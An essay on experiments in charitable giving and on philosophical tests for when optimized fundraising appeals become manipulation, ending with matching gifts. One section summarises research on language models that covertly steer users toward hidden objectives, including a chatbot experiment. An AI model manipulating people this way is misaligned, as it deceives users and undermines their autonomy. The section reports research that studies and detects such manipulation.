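# Where optimized persuasion becomes manipulation: evidence from experiments on charitable giving

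## How experiments on charitable giving work

Charitable giving is the voluntary payment of money to organizations that benefit others. Individuals in the United States gave about $392 billion in 2024, or 1.34% of GDP, according to industry figures cited in *Dynamic Charitable Giving* (Grunewald, Oslislo and colleagues, 2026). In *Charitable Giving*, a review of the economics research, Andreoni and Payne (2013) point out that people rarely give unless they are asked, whether by a friend, by a solicitor at the door or through a television commercial.

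Because donations depend so much on the request, charities and academics have spent decades varying it and recording what happens. The Commons Library's *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations* describes a review covering 1,339 studies and more than 2.1 million participants. These studies also bear on an older philosophical dispute about where manipulation begins. Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does without force, and some of it is manipulation, which is wrongful because of how it influences a person's decision. Philosophers mostly argue about the boundary using invented cases. Experiments on donation requests provide records of what people did when a charity asked one way rather than another, and sometimes of what they did afterwards.

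### Laboratory, online and field

Much laboratory work on giving uses the dictator game, in which one person receives a sum of money and decides alone how much of it to pass to a recipient. When the recipient is a charity, the game measures generosity. Crumpler and Grossman, in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, ran a version with 144 students at Saint Cloud State University in Minnesota. Each student sat alone at a table, opened a packet containing a code number, and picked one charity from a list of ten. The students then wrote down how to divide $10 ($15 in one session) between themselves and the charity, and dropped their sheets in a box. They later collected their earnings in envelopes marked only with their codes, so nobody could link a decision to a particular student. At the end, a proctor and a student monitor took the charities' checks to a mailbox, because the game works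 only if players trust that the charity will get the money.

In earlier charity games, people donated an average of between 30 and 50 percent of the money they were given. Americans give about 2 percent of their disposable income, according to Andreoni and Payne. This gap is a reason not to use laboratory giving to predict how much people give in ordinary life. Players are dividing money that a researcher gave them minutes earlier, and they know they are being studied. Laboratory experiments are good for isolating the effect of a single change in the rules.

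Online studies recruit people who do short tasks on a website for pay. The researcher adds a bonus to the fee, or a chance of winning one, shows each participant one randomly chosen version of a request, and asks how much of the bonus they want to give away. Samples can be large because each participant costs little. Weisz and Cikara, in *Merely increasing bids increases charitable donation*, recruited 6,153 people for six experiments. Diederich, Epperson and Goeschl (2022), in *How to Design the Ask?*, had 8,673 in a single experiment, which compared asking for money with asking people to fund units of a charitable good. Some online studies involve no money and ask only what people would do, which is weaker evidence because a generous answer costs nothing. Weisz and Cikara measured both intentions and actual donations, and the two moved in the same direction.

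In a field experiment, the charity varies its real appeals, and people respond with their own money, usually without knowing they are in an experiment. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, sent solicitors to 7,668 households around Chicago on behalf of a well-regarded local children's hospital and a little-known charity from another state. Some households got an unannounced visit. Others found a flyer on the doorknob a day ahead, giving the hour of the visit. A third group got a flyer that also had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed. When households are assigned to treatments at random, the groups start out alike, so a large difference between them afterwards is very probably due to the flyer.

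Realism has its price. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, stationed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston, and had them either ring in silence or also say "please give today". The researchers counted 17,622 passings but had only 16 blocks of time to assign to the four conditions. They had also overlooked a third door, by the recycling area, which shoppers turned out to be using. (They later went back to count traffic on days without any bell ringers.)

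### Counting the money

Most giving experiments report some combination of three numbers. The share who give is the number of donors divided by the number of people asked; fundraisers call it the response or conversion rate. The average gift is the mean among those who gave. Multiply the two and the result is the money raised per person asked. Suppose a charity sends two letters, each to 1,000 people chosen at random:

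| | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | 50 | 80 |
| Share who give | 5% | 8% |
| Average gift | $40 | $30 |
| Total raised | $2,000 | $2,400 |
| Raised per person asked | $2.00 | $2.40 |

Letter B has the smaller average gift, but it may not have made anyone give less. If 50 of its donors gave $40 each, as they would have under letter A, and the other 30 gave about $13 each, the extra small gifts alone lowered the average. Random assignment made the two groups of 1,000 people comparable, but not the 50 donors in one group and the 80 in the other. Money per person asked is therefore the safer basis for comparison, though chance can change it a lot. A single extra gift of $400 in response to letter A would erase B's lead, so tests of this kind need large audiences.

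The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, saw the same pattern when it added a line to a donation banner saying that the fundraiser would be over in an hour if everyone gave $3. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Wikimedia Lets Donor Research Guide Its Online Fundraising* reports 40 percent more donations and 20 percent more money, which implies an average gift about 14 percent smaller. Sometimes the request that attracts the most donors is not the one that raises the most money. Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Changes in Default Gift Amounts on Fundraising*, tested the suggested amounts on a PayPal donation page with more than 400,000 users. Replacing the $75 button with a $10 button produced more donors, while replacing it with a $200 button raised more money.

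### Why people give

Economists began with the simplest assumption, that donors care only about the result. Such a donor wants the children fed and doesn't care who pays. Her preferences have the form *u*(*x*, *G*), where *x* is what she keeps and *G* is everything the charity receives, including her own gift. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, argued that social pressure, guilt, sympathy and the desire for a "warm glow" may matter as well. Warm glow is the satisfaction of having given. Including it changes the formula to *u*(*x*, *G*, *g*), where *g* is her own gift, which she now values both because it adds to the total and because it is hers.

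The remaining motive is to escape the discomfort of refusing, which DellaVigna and colleagues model as a loss of utility from giving little or nothing to a solicitor in person. This motive is hard to separate from warm glow. Andreoni and Payne call warm glow something of a black box that could hold guilt and the wish for approval as well as pleasure, and relief at avoiding an awkward refusal could easily belong there too. But the difference matters to the donor, because someone who gives out of concern for the result or for the warm glow is glad of the chance, while someone who gives to end an uncomfortable moment may wish she had not been asked.

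A $10 gift on the doorstep doesn't show why the donor gave, so researchers have to set up situations in which different motives would lead to different behavior. Crumpler and Grossman told students that their chosen charity would receive exactly $10 whatever they did, because the experimenter would cut his own contribution by a dollar for every dollar a student gave. Giving therefore saved the experimenter money without adding to what the charity received, and anyone who cared only about that amount should have kept the whole stake. Of the 102 students who showed that they understood the rule, 57% gave something. The average gift among all 102, including those who gave nothing, was about a fifth of the stake.

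The experiment is good evidence that students cared about something besides the outcome of their gift, but weaker evidence that they gave for the warm glow. The two economists acknowledge that students may have given because they thought the experimenter wanted them to, much as people may give to please a fundraiser on the doorstep. Some students may also have been confused despite passing the screening check. In the early sessions, 77% of those who passed gave, compared with 51% in later sessions, where students first worked through a sample calculation.

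An older method measures crowd-out, which is how much a person's own gift falls when researchers take a dollar from her and give it to the charity. If she gives only to increase what the charity receives, her gift should fall by the full dollar, leaving both her and the charity with as much as before. For years researchers took any smaller drop as a sign that she was motivated by both warm glow and concern for what the charity receives. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, show that one such measurement cannot identify a person's motives. An 80-cent drop is consistent with someone who cares mainly about what the charity receives, but also with someone who gives only for warm glow, donates 80% of whatever money she has, and now has a dollar less.

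They addressed this by measuring crowd-out twice. They paired each participant with a child whose home had burned, and a foundation put a fixed sum toward books for that child. The participant could add to it, and nobody else would. When the foundation's sum was small, crowd-out was close to complete, as if people cared only about the child's books. When the sum was large, crowd-out was incomplete. We would expect this pattern if people give both to help the child and because they enjoy giving, since the pleasure of giving makes up more of their remaining motivation as the child's need shrinks.

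### What donors do besides give

Neither of those designs isolates the wish to avoid having to refuse. The most direct evidence for it is that people avoid being asked. In the Chicago experiment, the plain flyer cut the share of households opening the door by 9%, and the flyer with the tick-box cut it by 23%, whereas advance notice should have raised it if people enjoyed being asked. The tick-box flyer also cut the share who gave, by 28% for the local hospital and 40% for the other charity, and nearly all of the loss was in gifts of $10 or less. Only one household in 7,668 mailed a check or donated online, although both options were open to people who wanted to give but disliked doorstep conversations.

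People may also avoid an appeal because they sympathize with it too much. At the supermarket, hardly anyone avoided a silent bell ringer, but when the ringer spoke and the other door had no ringer, nearly a third of the shoppers heading for her door went elsewhere. Andreoni and colleagues compare them to someone who avoids chocolate cake because she likes it too much. A person may enjoy giving and know that a direct appeal will move her, but be unable to give every time. Avoidance is therefore evidence that an appeal burdens the people it reaches, but it doesn't show whether the burden is pressure or too much sympathy.

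Cancellations and refund requests come closer to showing that a donor has reversed the decision to give. *Dark Defaults*, a study of political campaigns that set donation forms to repeat a gift unless the donor changed the setting, estimates that the practice raised donations by over $43 million and refund requests by almost $3 million, or about seven cents in refund requests for each extra dollar donated. This figure is better read as a minimum for the share of unwanted gifts, because donors have to notice the charge and then take the trouble to complain. Counting people who unsubscribe from a charity's mailing list also includes those who never gave and did not want to be asked again, but some may unsubscribe only because they get too much email.

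Researchers can also ask donors whether they are satisfied, but people who have given money have a reason to think well of the decision, and a donor who believes something false about the charity may be content until she learns the truth.

Later gifts are better evidence than a first gift that donors accept how they were asked. Savchuk (2024) reports in *New Research Could Help Nonprofits Attract Millions of Online Donors* that the new PayPal buttons made users more likely to donate again for up to 18 months. Grunewald and colleagues followed more than 127,000 regular donors to a charity in Germany through six years, 7.6 million payments and 52 letters. Their study was not a randomized experiment, but administrative constraints, rather than anything about the donors, determined when letters went out. A one-time appeal cut the effect of a later request to raise the monthly payment by 32% when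 the two came 30 to 120 days apart. The reduction came from people who had ignored the appeal. They raised their payments by less than half as much as donors who had never received it, while those who had responded raised theirs by nearly four times as much. A charity that looked only at donations from the first letter would have missed these effects. Still, a second gift doesn't prove that the donor approves of how the charity obtained the first, since the same pressure can work twice.

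### From split tests to language models

Charities now routinely run field experiments. In a split test, or A/B test, the fundraiser divides an audience at random, shows each part a different version of a request, keeps the version that does best, and starts again with a new one. Resource Alliance's *Five fundraising optimisations backed by data* reports that Wikimedia's fundraising team runs hundreds of controlled tests a year. The differences are often tiny. GoFundMe Pro's *More donors give with 6-tile donation blocks* reports that completed donations fell by 0.53% when the donation platform showed four suggested amounts instead of six in September 2025. After enough rounds, a fundraiser can end up with a request that works very well for reasons nobody on the team can explain.

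A split test is designed to find the version that does best overall, but software can also search for the version that does best with each kind of person. The PayPal researchers used machine learning to decide who should see the $10 button and who the $200 one, which reduced the trade-off between attracting more donors and raising more money. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that adjusts these assignments while the experiment is still running, increasingly showing people the version that has worked for others like them. *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues, 2022) used one to choose which charity to show each participant based on survey answers. The study measured how participants felt about donating, and no money was actually donated. The gains from targeting were modest. Greenpeace was the best single choice for everyone.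 Compared with showing Greenpeace, showing liberals Planned Parenthood raised the average outcome by 7.2%, and showing conservatives the National Rifle Association raised it by 2.6%.

In all these cases a person writes the alternatives. A language model can also write them, including a different one for every recipient, or it can hold the whole conversation and respond to each hesitation. Developers can train such a system on the donations it brings in. All these methods produce an optimized request, meaning one whose wording, timing, audience or layout someone chose because it raised a measured outcome, usually donations.

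Andreoni and Payne warn their fellow economists against inferring that anything that increases donations is good for society. A narrower question is when a request that raises more money wrongs the person who receives it. Suppose letter B raises 40 cents more per person than letter A. Letter B might explain what a dollar buys. In a PayPal checkout test, a one-line description that did this nearly quadrupled the share of people who gave, compared with no description. But letter B might instead give a false deadline or make it embarrassing to refuse, and the fundraiser's table of results would look the same.

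## What separates manipulation from persuasion: six proposed tests

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives someone reasons and leaves her to weigh them, and coercion, which leaves her no reasonable choice, as when a robber threatens her. A fundraiser who shames someone into giving falls between the two, but so does one who smiles at her, so not everything in between can be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most narrower accounts by whether they define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Other philosophers ask whether the manipulator hides what he is doing, or whether he cares if his methods give people reasons.

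Several of these philosophers define manipulation without assuming that it is wrong. By their definitions, a parent who manipulates a toddler into wearing a coat may have done nothing wrong. Each definition also suggests what would make manipulation by a charity wrongful.

### Bypassing judgment

On the most popular account, a manipulator takes a decision away from someone by bypassing her ability to check an option against her beliefs and values, or by stopping that ability from working properly. Someone who offers her reasons relies on that ability instead. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, calls this the Bypass or Subvert View and argues that it is false.

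It is unclear how literally to take "bypass". A subliminal message that made people drink Coke would bypass judgment completely, but the power of such messages is almost certainly exaggerated. A guilt trip would not count on this literal reading, because it works only if its target thinks about what she has heard. Yet if "bypass" covers every influence other than argument, it includes far too much. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) gives two examples, an applicant who dresses up for a job interview and a customer who smiles at a clerk.

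Gorin objects from the other side, with cases of manipulation by good reasons. Candidate Green wants to be president only to cut greenhouse gases, and knows that she can't win on that issue. She learns from pollsters which policies voters like, argues well for them, wins, and brings in emissions rules that most of her supporters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may have been the right ones. Her voters then had good reasons to choose her and acted on them, yet she seems to have manipulated them. In another case, a man gives a woman honest, sensible advice for two months so that she will believe an enormous lie he is planning, but he has to leave the country before he can tell it.

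These cases are convincing evidence against the claim that manipulation must damage someone's reasoning. They are weaker evidence that giving someone good reasons can be enough to wrong them, because Green and the would-be liar both hide a purpose that their audience would want to know about. Gorin's darkest case has a different weakness as evidence. James stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques, who believes that life without God would not be worth living. James presents the best arguments for atheism, and Jacques kills himself. James presumably keeps quiet about the inheritance, but mentioning it would hardly help, because the wrong seems to lie in profiting from the ruin of the man he is persuading.

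In *Defining Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) gives a more flexible version of the idea, describing manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". People are entitled to run their own lives, and they can't if others bypass their ability to reflect. The definition covers trickery and covert influence without treating them as the same thing. Sunstein's earlier work asked whether an influence "sufficiently" engaged that capacity, and Cohen objects that we can tell how much is sufficient only from social convention. Someone who drops a coin in a busker's hat because she likes the tune has hardly deliberated, but the busker hasn't disrespected her. The new wording handles this case better, but applying it depends mostly on what counts as "respect". Sunstein offers the definition as covering an important set of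 cases rather than all of them.

### Trickery

The philosopher Robert Noggle models manipulation on lying. Beliefs should be true, and a liar gives his victim a false one. Other states of mind have standards too. An emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. In 1996 Noggle concluded that manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such standards, with lying as a special case.

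This account suits charities because it leaves room for honest emotion. A photograph of a hungry child isn't manipulative merely because it makes people sad, since sadness is a fitting response to hunger. It becomes manipulative if the fundraiser is trying to produce more alarm than the facts justify. The account also depends on the influencer's own view of the facts. A fundraiser who repeats a false statistic in good faith has not manipulated anyone by Noggle's standard, although the donor is as badly informed as if he had lied. (Other defenders of the trickery view use an objective standard instead.)

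Cohen's counterexample is a request for money. A shrewd beggar watches a family until they enter a shop that sells expensive chocolates, then walks up to the father. The father often gives to charity but prefers organizations to individuals, and he would not have stopped for the beggar in the street a minute earlier. Now his hand is in his pocket, his children are watching, and he would feel embarrassed to eat the chocolates in front of a poor man, so he gives. Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated him, even though the father has no false beliefs, his feelings suit the situation, and he acts on values he holds.

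Every request draws attention to one cause at the expense of others. If Noggle answered that the beggar drew the father's attention away from charities the father thinks more deserving, that reply would make nearly all fundraising count as trickery. A better explanation of our unease is that the beggar chose the moment when it was hardest for the father to say no.

### Pressure short of coercion

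One account from medical ethics is based on how hard it is to refuse. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug without being convinced that he needs it, because his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse without enormous difficulty, but they point out that refusing is "awkward". On this account, persuasion makes refusing no harder, coercion makes it so hard that we couldn't expect a reasonable person to do it, and manipulation falls somewhere in between.

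Cohen notes that plenty of manipulation involves no pressure. If I list the option I favor first because I know that order affects people's choices, I haven't made it harder to choose another one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most writers on pressure say only that it is one way to manipulate. Another of Cohen's examples is a stronger objection to judging influence by the amount of pressure. A gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who likes toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. The offer may be much harder to resist, but only the threat is coercion.

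In 2025 Noggle tried to explain both trickery and pressure with what he calls the Mistake Account. Trickery gives people a faulty state of mind, and manipulative pressure gets them to act against their own better judgment, as when someone gives in to a nag just to get some peace. Cohen offers a counterexample in which a couple disagree about a camping trip. During the discussion, one parent asks the children who wants to go, and they cheer. The other parent now correctly judges that going is better than disappointing them. She has made no mistake, and she knows what her partner did.

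The same goes for a person who gives $5 on the doorstep to end an awkward conversation. If refusing would bother her more than losing $5, paying is sensible. Her complaint is that the solicitor put her in that position.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing a person's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes it. Most people share some of these weaknesses, such as the tendency to judge a number by the one they saw just before it. Others are particular to one person, such as a teenager's insecurity on a bad day. The authors argue that we are always under influence, and that this usually does no harm because we can notice an influence and allow for it. We can't allow for one that we are unaware of and couldn't easily discover, so someone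 who steers us in this way has decided for us how to act.

Open guilt-tripping is the standard counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. In a case by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice sees what he is doing, but she feels terrible and cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use guilt like this have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed, in which case they have only attempted manipulation.

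This reply seems wrong about Janice, whose guilt doesn't go away when she understands where it came from. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds that requiring hiddenness makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride has done the same thing whether or not the buyer sees through him. Klenk also worries that governments that accept this definition may find it easier to tell the public to be more vigilant than to restrain manipulators. Even if manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, hiding an influence may still be one way of wronging someone.

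### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account focuses on how the manipulator chooses his method. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it will reveal to her any reasons she has to do so. He may use facts if they work. Klenk first called this carelessness, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word made people think of someone lazy, when many manipulators plan meticulously, so he now calls it the indifference view.

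The account explains why Candidate Green troubles us, since she would have argued for any policy that polled well. It also counts a lot of harmless influence as manipulation. Klenk accepts that, by this definition, parents often permissibly manipulate small children.

Suppose a charity tests twenty letters and keeps whichever raises the most, without caring why. The winner is a clear account of what a donation buys. By Klenk's definition the charity has acted manipulatively, although its readers received the information they needed. It seems more accurate to criticize the charity's way of choosing letters than the letter itself. Another of Cohen's cases, which he uses against Gorin, suggests that the indifference view may also miss some manipulation. Michael gives Rachel excellent career advice for her own good and explains the reasons. He plans to do the same thing himself and knows that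 she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he deliberately sounds bored. He is managing her even though he cares a good deal about whether she sees the reasons.

### Definitions written for AI

Researchers who study manipulation by AI systems have borrowed from all these accounts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2024 framework by El-Sayed and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It defines manipulation as the part of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, and it distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason for herself, and by the paper's definition manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for her.

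A regulator's choice among these harms matters a good deal. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that shamed a million people into giving $3 each might not meet that condition, even if all of them resented it.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) separate whether something is manipulation from whether it is wrong. To identify manipulation, they look at how far the system conceals its influence, whether it exploits weaknesses, and whether it tailors its approach to the individual. To judge whether it is wrong, they ask who benefits, how vulnerable the user is, and whether she can reverse the result. They also give a reason not to rely on lists of suspicious tactics: in conversations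 between 1,035 people and a chatbot, the tactics that existing detection methods picked out did not track how far people's beliefs moved.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation more narrowly, as covertly steering someone toward an objective that the system hides from them. This definition would cover a budgeting assistant that quietly steered its users toward donating, but not a fundraising chatbot that announced its purpose in the first line, even if the chatbot then made it very hard to refuse.

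Most of these definitions also mention deliberate or covert aims, which are hard to establish in a language model. Smith and colleagues note that manipulation may emerge from how developers train a system, even without a malicious instruction. When a model has learned from donations alone, examining the request and its effects is easier than determining what the model intended.

### Six tests and what would count as failing them

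Every single definition proposed so far has counterexamples, and Cohen doubts that any definition could avoid them. Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advises finding the feature of an influence that makes people call it manipulative, then asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. The accounts above suggest six such features, and we can check for each without knowing what the fundraiser was thinking.

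A request fails the **truth test** if it works through false or misleading claims or impressions. This is the trickery account limited to beliefs, except that the fundraiser doesn't have to know they are false. The test includes impressions because a person can mislead without saying anything false, as in Sunstein's example of an airline that advertises a $199 ticket and doesn't mention $100 in fees. The sign of failure is that donors come away with a false belief and those who learn the truth give less. If learning the truth doesn't change how much donors give, the claim was still false, but the request didn't depend on it.

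Under the **awareness test**, which comes from Susser and colleagues, a request fails if it works only while the person does not notice what is being done. A researcher can apply the test by telling some people about the technique before they decide. If the effect disappears among them, the request fails. Smith and colleagues did something similar with 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot that had a harmful hidden objective. When the screen labeled and explained the chatbot's tactics, beliefs moved 78% less toward that objective. But people also read in the labels that the chatbot was manipulating them and what harm might follow, which might make anyone back away from an adviser. A neutral description of the technique would be a fairer test.

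**The refusal test.** On the pressure account, a request fails if people comply mainly because it makes saying no hard or awkward. Researchers can look for this by giving some people an easy, private way to decline, as the tick-box flyer did in Chicago, and measuring how much the number of gifts falls. The word "mainly" matters because nearly every request made in person is a little awkward to refuse.

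**The reasons test.** A request fails if it works by bypassing the person's judgement instead of giving it something relevant to weigh. This test draws on the Bypass or Subvert View, on Sunstein and on Klenk. Cohen cites research in which people let a stranger use the photocopier ahead of them because he "had to make some copies", which is true but doesn't explain why he should go first. The fundraising equivalent is a gift that depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the buttons, rather than on facts donors say they care about. The main difficulty is deciding what is irrelevant. Cohen defends a cafeteria customer who takes the salad in front of him because his lunch break is short, and a donor who clicks the middle amount may also be saving time.

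**The regret test.** A request fails if informed donors, on reflection, would not stand by the gift or the way the charity obtained it. None of the accounts defines manipulation by regret, but Susser and colleagues observe that people who discover they have been manipulated feel "played". Refund requests and cancellations are signs of regret, but a more direct check is to tell donors how the charity got their money and ask whether they would give again. The result can still differ from those of the other tests. Gorin imagines a doctor who words the options so that a severely depressed patient will make the choice her own considered judgment supports. The patient may be grateful afterwards, although the method might not have worked if she had noticed it.

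**The interests test.** A request fails if it serves the asker at the expense of the person asked. Barnhill's definition of manipulation includes a similar condition, that the influence typically works against the target's self-interest. Sunstein explains the reasoning in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*. People generally know what is good for them, so choices that someone else has engineered are more likely to promote that person's welfare than their own. Evidence of failure would be that donors ended up worse off than people who weren't asked, while the asker gained. Few philosophers, if any, think that harm is the only thing wrong with manipulation, since it seems possible to wrong someone by manipulating her for her own good.

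### Two appeals

For comparison with the beggar in the chocolate shop, suppose a charity truthfully writes to its past donors that a mosquito net costs $5 to buy and deliver, and that it hopes to send 2,000 of them to one district before the rains. It encloses a form for anyone who would like to help.

| Test | Letter about nets | Beggar in the chocolate shop |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Passes | Passes, if he is as poor as he looks |
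| Awareness | Passes | Fails, if the father would have refused on learning that the man had picked his moment |
| Refusal | Passes | Fails, if embarrassment was the main reason he gave |
| Reasons | Passes | Passes, since the man's need is relevant |
| Regret | Passes, if informed donors would give again | Unclear, since he may approve of the gift and resent the ambush |
| Interests | Depends on what counts as an interest | Depends on what counts as an interest |

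The beggar can pass the truth and reasons tests but fail the refusal test, so a charity that checked only its facts and arguments would find nothing wrong with his method. Several of the verdicts also depend on what the father would have done if his children had been outside, or if someone had told him about the beggar's plan. The story leaves this out. Researchers can use experiments to answer such questions for a large number of people, even when nobody can answer them for one person.

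The interests test is hard to apply to either appeal. If a person's interests are only her money and comfort, then almost every donation works against them, including the one for nets. The letter passes only because the main beneficiaries are the people who sleep under the nets, while the beggar is asking for himself. It would be strange to judge a hungry man more harshly than a salaried fundraiser for that reason. We could instead count whatever a person cares about among her interests, so that a donor who wants fewer children to get malaria gains something when she pays for a net. This is more plausible, but it makes the interests test hard to distinguish from the regret test, because the obvious way to find out whether a gift served what she cares about is to ask whether she stands by it.

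## Truth: matching gifts, deadlines and misleading claims

In a matching gift, one large donor promises to add a fixed amount to each of other people's donations, usually up to a limit. The charity can then tell potential donors that a $50 gift will bring in $100. This is a factual claim about what their money will do, so matching gifts are a good first case for the truth test.

### What a match adds

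Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, worked with a liberal American nonprofit that campaigns on civil liberties. In August 2005 the nonprofit sent a four-page letter about Supreme Court nominations to 50,083 people who had given to it since 1991. For two-thirds of them, chosen at random, the letter had an extra paragraph announcing that another member would match their donation. The match, stated on the reply card, was $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar given. The economists also varied the example gift and the limit on the matching money.

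Without a match, 1.8% of people gave and the charity raised 81 cents per letter. With a match, 2.2% gave and the charity raised 97 cents per letter, not counting the matching money. Offering a richer match made no clear difference, although fundraising consultants had long advised that it attracts more donors. Letters offering $1, $2 and $3 for each dollar donated raised 94 cents, $1.03 and 94 cents, differences small enough to be chance. Changing the limit on the matching money or the example donation in the letter made no meaningful difference either.

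Economists think of a match as a cut in the price of giving. If the large donor adds *m* dollars to every dollar given, getting a dollar to the charity costs other donors 1/(1 + *m*) dollars, or 50 cents when *m* is 1 and 25 cents when *m* is 3. Readers of the letter responded to the existence of a match, but they didn't detectably respond to the further cut from 50 cents to 25. Someone who wants the charity to end up with $100 can give $50 at the higher price and only $25 at the lower one, so a flat total doesn't prove that donors ignored the price. But a lower price should also bring in new donors, and the share who gave hardly moved, from 2.1% to 2.3%.

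It seems more likely that most readers took the match as a sign that a wealthy donor thought well of the charity, or that this was an important moment to give. Karlan and List discuss both possibilities. They also found that the match increased donations per letter by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush and had almost no effect elsewhere, although the price of giving was the same everywhere.

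Later results are mixed. In *Small matches and charitable giving*, Karlan, List and Shafir (2011) wrote to nearly 20,000 past donors and found only weak evidence that matching worked. Active supporters tended to respond well, while lapsed donors ignored the offer or gave less because of it. A match may also reduce later giving. In *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?*, Meier followed students in Zurich after a match and found that those who had received the offer went on to give less than those who hadn't.

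In *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions*, Epperson and Reif (2019) review the experiments and conclude that a match seldom reduces what people give out of their own pockets in the short run, and that matching above one-to-one hasn't brought in significantly more overall in field experiments. In *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving*, Clochard, Dey and colleagues (2025) combined estimates from 26 papers. Their average implies that halving the price of giving raises what donors initially pay by about 25%, or about 14% after a correction for publication bias. Both figures pool matches with rebates, which return part of the donation to the donor.

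Poorer donors may respond differently to matching. For *Charitable giving by the poor*, Adena, Hakimov and Huck worked with a lender in Kyrgyzstan that asked more than 180,000 of its clients to support social projects. They predicted that people with little money would be more sensitive to the price of giving, and matching did increase the amount clients gave from their own money. *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, a summary of Huck's research, reports a 37% increase in total giving.

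### Announcing the gift instead

A matching offer combines the news that a large donor exists with the claim that his gift depends on the reader's. Karlan and List had no letter that gave the news alone. Huck, Rasul and Shephard (2015), in *Comparing Charitable Fundraising Schemes*, did. In June 2006 the Bavarian State Opera wrote to 25,000 people who had bought tickets, asking them to support music workshops for disadvantaged and disabled schoolchildren. The letters differed in one paragraph. One version mentioned no large donor. Another said that a donor had already committed €60,000, which was not enough to fund the whole project. The rest offered to use up to €60,000 for matching on various terms, including these three:

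| What the opera told readers | Share who gave | Average gift | Raised per letter, without the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a large donor | 3.7% | €74 | €2.79 |
| A donor is giving €60,000 | 3.5% | €132 | €4.62 |
| He will add 50 cents per euro | 4.2% | €101 | €4.19 |
| He will add €1 per euro | 4.2% | €92 | €3.84 |
| He will add €20 to any gift | 4.7% | €69 | €3.27 |

The plain announcement raised the most. Its lead over the euro-for-euro match in money per letter could be due to chance, but the difference in average gift probably isn't. The last row suggests that at least some recipients read the terms. The offer to add €20 to any gift, however small, attracted the most donors and the smallest gifts, as we would expect if people had worked out that a small gift was enough to secure the €20.

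Rondeau and List (2008), in *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, also found that announcing a large gift increased donations in the field while matching did not. But Epperson and Reif cite a later experiment in which a one-to-one match attracted slightly more donors than an announcement and raised about 2% more money. Still, a charity would have little reason to expect a loss from replacing matching with a simple announcement, at least if its donors are similar to opera-goers in Munich.

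### Matches that change nothing

The matching donors for the opera and for Karlan and List's letters paid only in response to other gifts, but many other matching donors may give whether or not anyone else does. In 2011, the charity evaluator GiveWell explained in *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving* that it could easily have arranged a match like this. Some donors were already planning six-figure gifts to the charities it recommended and would almost certainly have agreed to call them "matches", even though the charities would have received the money anyway.

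Suppose a woman gives $50 because a charity told her a donor would match it. How much her gift adds depends on what the donor would have done with the matching $50 if she had given nothing.

| If she hadn't given, the other $50 would have gone to | What her gift adds |
|---|---|
| The same charity, because the donor always meant to give it | $50 |
| The same charity, because other people's gifts would have used up the match | $50 |
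| A different charity that she thinks equally good | $100 for this charity, but $50 less for the other |
| Nothing she cares about | $100 |

The second row applies even when the large donor is sincere. If he will match up to $50,000 and the charity is sure to raise $80,000, no ordinary donor's gift increases the amount he gives.

Jeff Kaufman, who writes about effective giving, describes a similar range of cases in *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*. He suggests ignoring a match unless the large donor is willing to match gifts to any charity. An employer's matching scheme can work this way, in which case the employee decides where the extra money goes. He recommends that charities that want to encourage donors as a match does, but without misleading them, have the large donor give first and then challenge others to give too. This is close to the letter that did best in Munich.

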